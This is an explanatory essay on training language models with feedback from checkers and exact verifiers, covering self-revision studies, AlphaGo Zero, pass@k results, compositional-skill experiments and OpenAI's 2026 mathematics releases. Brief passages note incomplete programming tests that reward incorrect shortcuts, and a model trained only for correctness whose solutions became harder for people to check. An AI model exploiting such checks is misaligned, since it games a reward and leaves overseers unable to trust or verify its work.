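In one test, Qwen3-8B attempted mathematics problems that it rarely or never solved. A checker commented on each solution and the model revised it, up to 20 times. With an untrained checker, the scores it gave rose from round to round, but accuracy did not change. With a trained checker, accuracy kept rising. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all of 32 attempts, it reached 5.5%, compared with 2.7% for single answers from a model four times as large. On the hardest of a set of science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without a checker, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one.

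Much of the information in what Wu and Raghunathan call self-improvement came from whoever wrote the reference solutions. The model contributed its ability to compare two solutions, and training turned what it learned from those comparisons into a skill it could use on new problems.

They also used the checker to train the model that writes the solutions. They started with a version that had already been trained on mathematics, with correct answers as the reward, until it stopped improving. It then practised revising its work in response to the checker's comments, again with a reward for a correct final answer. Its first attempts, made before it received any comments, also improved. On the somewhat easier group of problems, their accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while the same amount of extra ordinary training produced no improvement.

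To find out how much the reference solutions mattered, Wu and Raghunathan repeated this with the model commenting on its own work.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers as reward, until improvement stopped | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| The same reward, with the model's own comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| The same reward, with comments from the trained checker | 31.2% | 43.3% |

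Most of the gain in first attempts came without any reference solutions. The training in the middle row still relied on outside feedback, because it used the answer key. But the training in the first row used the same answer key, and the model stopped improving at 23.7%. The model learned more from the same correct answers once it had practised finding its own mistakes, so the feedback did not set that limit.

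## Training on exact checks: games, code and mathematics

An exact check never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, so it removes the feedback errors that limited many of the models described so far. Board games are the clearest case, because the rules determine who won. Programs that learned only from the results of games have far surpassed every human player, but results have been more mixed for language models trained on exact checks of mathematics and code.

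### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its neural networks had first learned to imitate human experts' moves, then improved by playing against themselves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

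AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games and from search, which means trying out possible continuations before choosing a move. Suppose the network favours move A, but the search finds that the opponent has a strong reply and that move B is better. The program plays B, and training teaches the network to suggest B in similar positions. The next search then starts from better suggestions, so its choices improve too. Because the search kept choosing better moves than the network would alone, the program did not level off the way self-judging language models do when their answers catch up with their judgement.

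Search could also repeat the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly rates a formation of stones as safe, a search that relies on its estimates may do the same. But the network is also trained to predict who won each game, so training can correct the error once the results of some games show that the formation is unsafe.

A win or loss carries the most information, one bit, when both players are equally likely to win, but only about 0.08 bits when one of them wins 99% of the time. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its results stay informative as it improves.

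The evaluator here is a rule for counting points. It is far less intelligent than the program it trains and could not suggest a good move, but it always identifies the winner correctly. A human champion who rated each move would be a much more intelligent evaluator, but could still hold the program back by marking down strong moves that she did not understand. The accuracy of feedback is therefore a separate question from the intelligence of its source.

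Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Until then, the strongest chess programs had evaluated positions using formulas that human experts had refined over several decades.

### Why an answer has to appear before it can earn a reward

When a language model trains with a checker, the average change in its parameters is proportional to

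Σ over answers y of π(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, r(y) is the reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change that makes y more likely. An excellent answer with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing to this sum.

In practice, the model writes only a few answers to each problem. If it writes eight and all are wrong, their rewards are all the same and GRPO doesn't change the model, even though the checker would accept a correct answer. When one answer in a thousand is correct, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a correct one, and when one in a million is correct, the model needs about 125,000 groups on average to produce one.

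Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this problem is worse for language models than it was for AlphaGo Zero. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, whereas a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times per answer. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first clumsy games because even a random game of Go has a winner, but random tokens almost never solve a mathematics problem. A language model therefore needs pretraining to make sensible answers likely enough to earn rewards. But pretraining also determines which answers the model tries, and answers very different from those usually fail.

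### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues tested whether this limits models in practice by comparing base models with versions that other groups had trained on exact checks. The mathematical tests covered six sets of problems and used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. For programming and problems with pictures, the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers drew up to 1,024 answers to each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

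The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

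| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, with almost no loss in the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three ended slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts. Further training clearly lowered the share solved within 256 attempts and added little to first-attempt accuracy.

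On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model missed. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained version's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

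Another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to imitate solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A network of this size could therefore learn better reasoning from a stronger model's solutions than training on its own attempts had produced, so its size did not cause the limit.

### How to read pass@k

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 63%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 70%. The trained model is much better for someone who reads only one answer, but worse for someone who can generate 128 answers and keep one that passes an exact check.

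A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of them in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. They excluded one ambiguous case and found that the base model had given valid reasoning for five of six problems and the trained model for four. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because a guess will rarely pass a whole set of tests.

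Even the paper's own example of a correct solution by the base model contains mistakes. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model uses a sound method, but it adds the numbers of owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. A program that checks only the final answer gives this solution full reward.

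Failing 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a problem is beyond a model. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write any solution. Whether training has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable therefore depends partly on how many attempts a model is allowed before it is judged unable to solve a problem.

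The distinction matters less for long tasks. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will complete the solution 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now write solutions that the base model would almost never have written.

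### Does longer training help?

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model past its base model at large k. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that it can. But longer training alone can't be enough, because it made pass@256 worse in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the collapse to the choice of problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. But the training still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and it can lose rarer ones that would solve other problems. Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model for 20 rounds on about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth round and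 the last, its average score on two harder problem sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

During this training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve, so the total fell. A few of these gains may be luck, since a problem with a 1 in 500 chance of being solved on each attempt can easily go unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and be solved in the next.

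A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is more convincing. They trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their training penalised wrong answers instead of ignoring groups in which every answer failed. Making those answers less likely leaves more probability for everything else the model might write, including correct solutions it has not yet tried. A model can therefore learn from an exact check that rejects all its answers, although the check doesn't show what a correct answer looks like.

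Their full method concentrates on problems that the model seldom or never solves. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger sets, pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, and first attempts were slightly less accurate than after GRPO. The method prevented the losses that Yue and colleagues found, but its gain beyond the base model was small.

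*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a smaller Qwen model. Short training corrected the model's usual answer to 29 school mathematics problems, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper concludes that sustained training can add modest gains in reasoning if the model has enough room to improve.

### Building new skills from old ones

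Nobody knows exactly what is in a large model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell which of its skills are new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. The pretraining problems took between 2 and 10 operations to solve. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

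On problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved first attempts but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard brought no such gain. These results suggest that Yue and colleagues found little new ability partly because they tested standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well.

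The models also needed some earlier exposure to a subject. Zhang and colleagues set the same kind of arithmetic problem in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. If none of the pretraining examples came from a setting, or only 0.1% did, later practice did not teach the model to solve problems in that setting. If 1% did, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, although it had seen only the simplest examples from that setting in pretraining.

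In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills. They first taught it functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to apply one function to the output of another, including in pairs it had never practised and in chains longer than any in training. The skill carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the separate operations. Training the model to predict the text of the same data did not have these effects.

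But models had to practise combining skills to get reliably better at it. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, without any problems that needed two of them together. The models often got more than 69% of the separate problems right but usually failed to combine the skills, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on single operations did not reliably help with tasks that combine them. Both studies used exact checks, but models that practised only separate skills were never rewarded for combining them.

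*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared practice on single steps with practice on three-step problems, using two copies of a model that had already learned from three-step examples. After 300 training steps, single-step practice had raised accuracy on four-step problems by 10 points, to 14.8%, while three-step practice had raised it by 37.8 points, to 42.6%. *Composition-RL* (2026) found the same pattern in ordinary mathematics by joining problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Practice on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 70.1% to 80.4%.

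The model must also know the individual skills that a problem combines. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that had imitated solutions to problems combining several skills scored 10.5% on the test of unfamiliar problems. When it learned the skills separately first and then practised combining them with reinforcement learning, it scored 36.9%.

Combining known steps is different from inventing a method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a model two kinds of puzzle in an unfamiliar number system. In one, it had to apply a list of operations to a given number. In the other, it had to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest to do backwards. Some copies of the model had seen only solutions that work forwards, some only backwards, and some a random mixture. Before reinforcement learning, all three groups solved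 about 80% of short puzzles.

On longer puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the mixed group to at least 95%, because the model learned which method suited which puzzle. The forward group levelled off at about 60% and the backward group at about 50%. Neither group discovered the method it lacked, even though the check was exact and the other method would have earned more reward. The experiment used one small model and a narrow task, so larger models might still be able to invent methods.

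### New mathematics in 2026

Larger models have since produced proofs that mathematicians did not have. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI released the proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Lean users can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no such marks. OpenAI claimed it spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many others it had tried without success.

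On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant enough. The model's success rate is therefore unclear. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, but mathematicians have not confirmed it.

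Only some of the proofs have passed a mechanical check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It said an internal audit had found the problems. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the results.

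The ten proofs from August are thus the better evidence that a model can go beyond what people had written down. The October results without a Lean version rest on the company's claim alone until specialists have worked through them. Lean also has a public leaderboard that accepts proofs from outside participants and checks them automatically, so its results don't depend on a developer's word. The leading system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 problems, but the organisers prefer problems with a known solution, so a high score mostly shows skill at writing formal proofs.

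We can't tell from a proof, even a perfect one, what feedback trained the model that wrote it. Exact checks, human experts or other models could have judged its practice proofs. OpenAI has not named the October model, and press accounts of the release do not describe its training. The use of Lean for the final proofs doesn't show how the model was trained. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model worked on the solution for about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Lean may therefore have been used only at the end. Asher (2025) noted in a forum for Lean users that an earlier OpenAI model had solved olympiad problems without Lean or any other tool, which leaves open whether its training had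 used them.

It can also be unclear how much of the mathematics came from people. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the mathematician who lists these problems online corrected the claim, because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he did not know about. Those solutions could have passed an exact check without showing that the model had surpassed its sources.

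### What an exact check leaves out

Incomplete programming tests can reward incorrect shortcuts. Lean avoids this problem by checking the whole proof, but the statement written in Lean may differ from the theorem its author had in mind. For example, a mathematician who wants to prove something about all networks with a certain property might mistakenly define the property so that no network has it. Any claim about all such networks is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it, so people still have to check the definitions.

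A checker also doesn't supply the problems. In Go, the program always had an opponent of the right strength because it played itself. In mathematics, someone has to supply problems that the model can solve occasionally but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues recommend searching for these again whenever the model improves, since it may now be able to solve problems that were too hard before. A badly chosen set can stop a model from improving even if the checker grades every answer correctly. Checkers also can't determine which theorems are worth proving, and OpenAI made that judgement itself for the October release.

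Many tasks have no exact check, and there is little direct evidence that models get better at them by training on tasks that do. Yuan and colleagues' model transferred its skill to a new task, and Zhang and colleagues' models to new settings, but these also had exact answers. Written proofs are an intermediate case. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a model's attempts at ten research problems and notes that such proofs, unlike short answers, are hard to judge without experts. Sound proofs from a model trained only on short answers would be good evidence of transfer, but confirming this requires knowing how the model was trained.

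Developers can also try to train reasoning without a checker. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that helps it predict a reference answer. The paper reports that the reasoning stayed varied and long during training, and that its quality, as judged by another language model, held steady or improved. This method extends reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check, but someone must first write a good answer, so the quality of the demonstrations matters again.

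Correctness can improve while other qualities get worse. When OpenAI trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, people found its solutions harder to check. The October manuscripts may have a similar fault. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the proof of one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". This is one reader's opinion of one paper, and it doesn't show that training on exact checks caused the bad writing, but checking only whether a proof is valid doesn't reward a model for making it readable.
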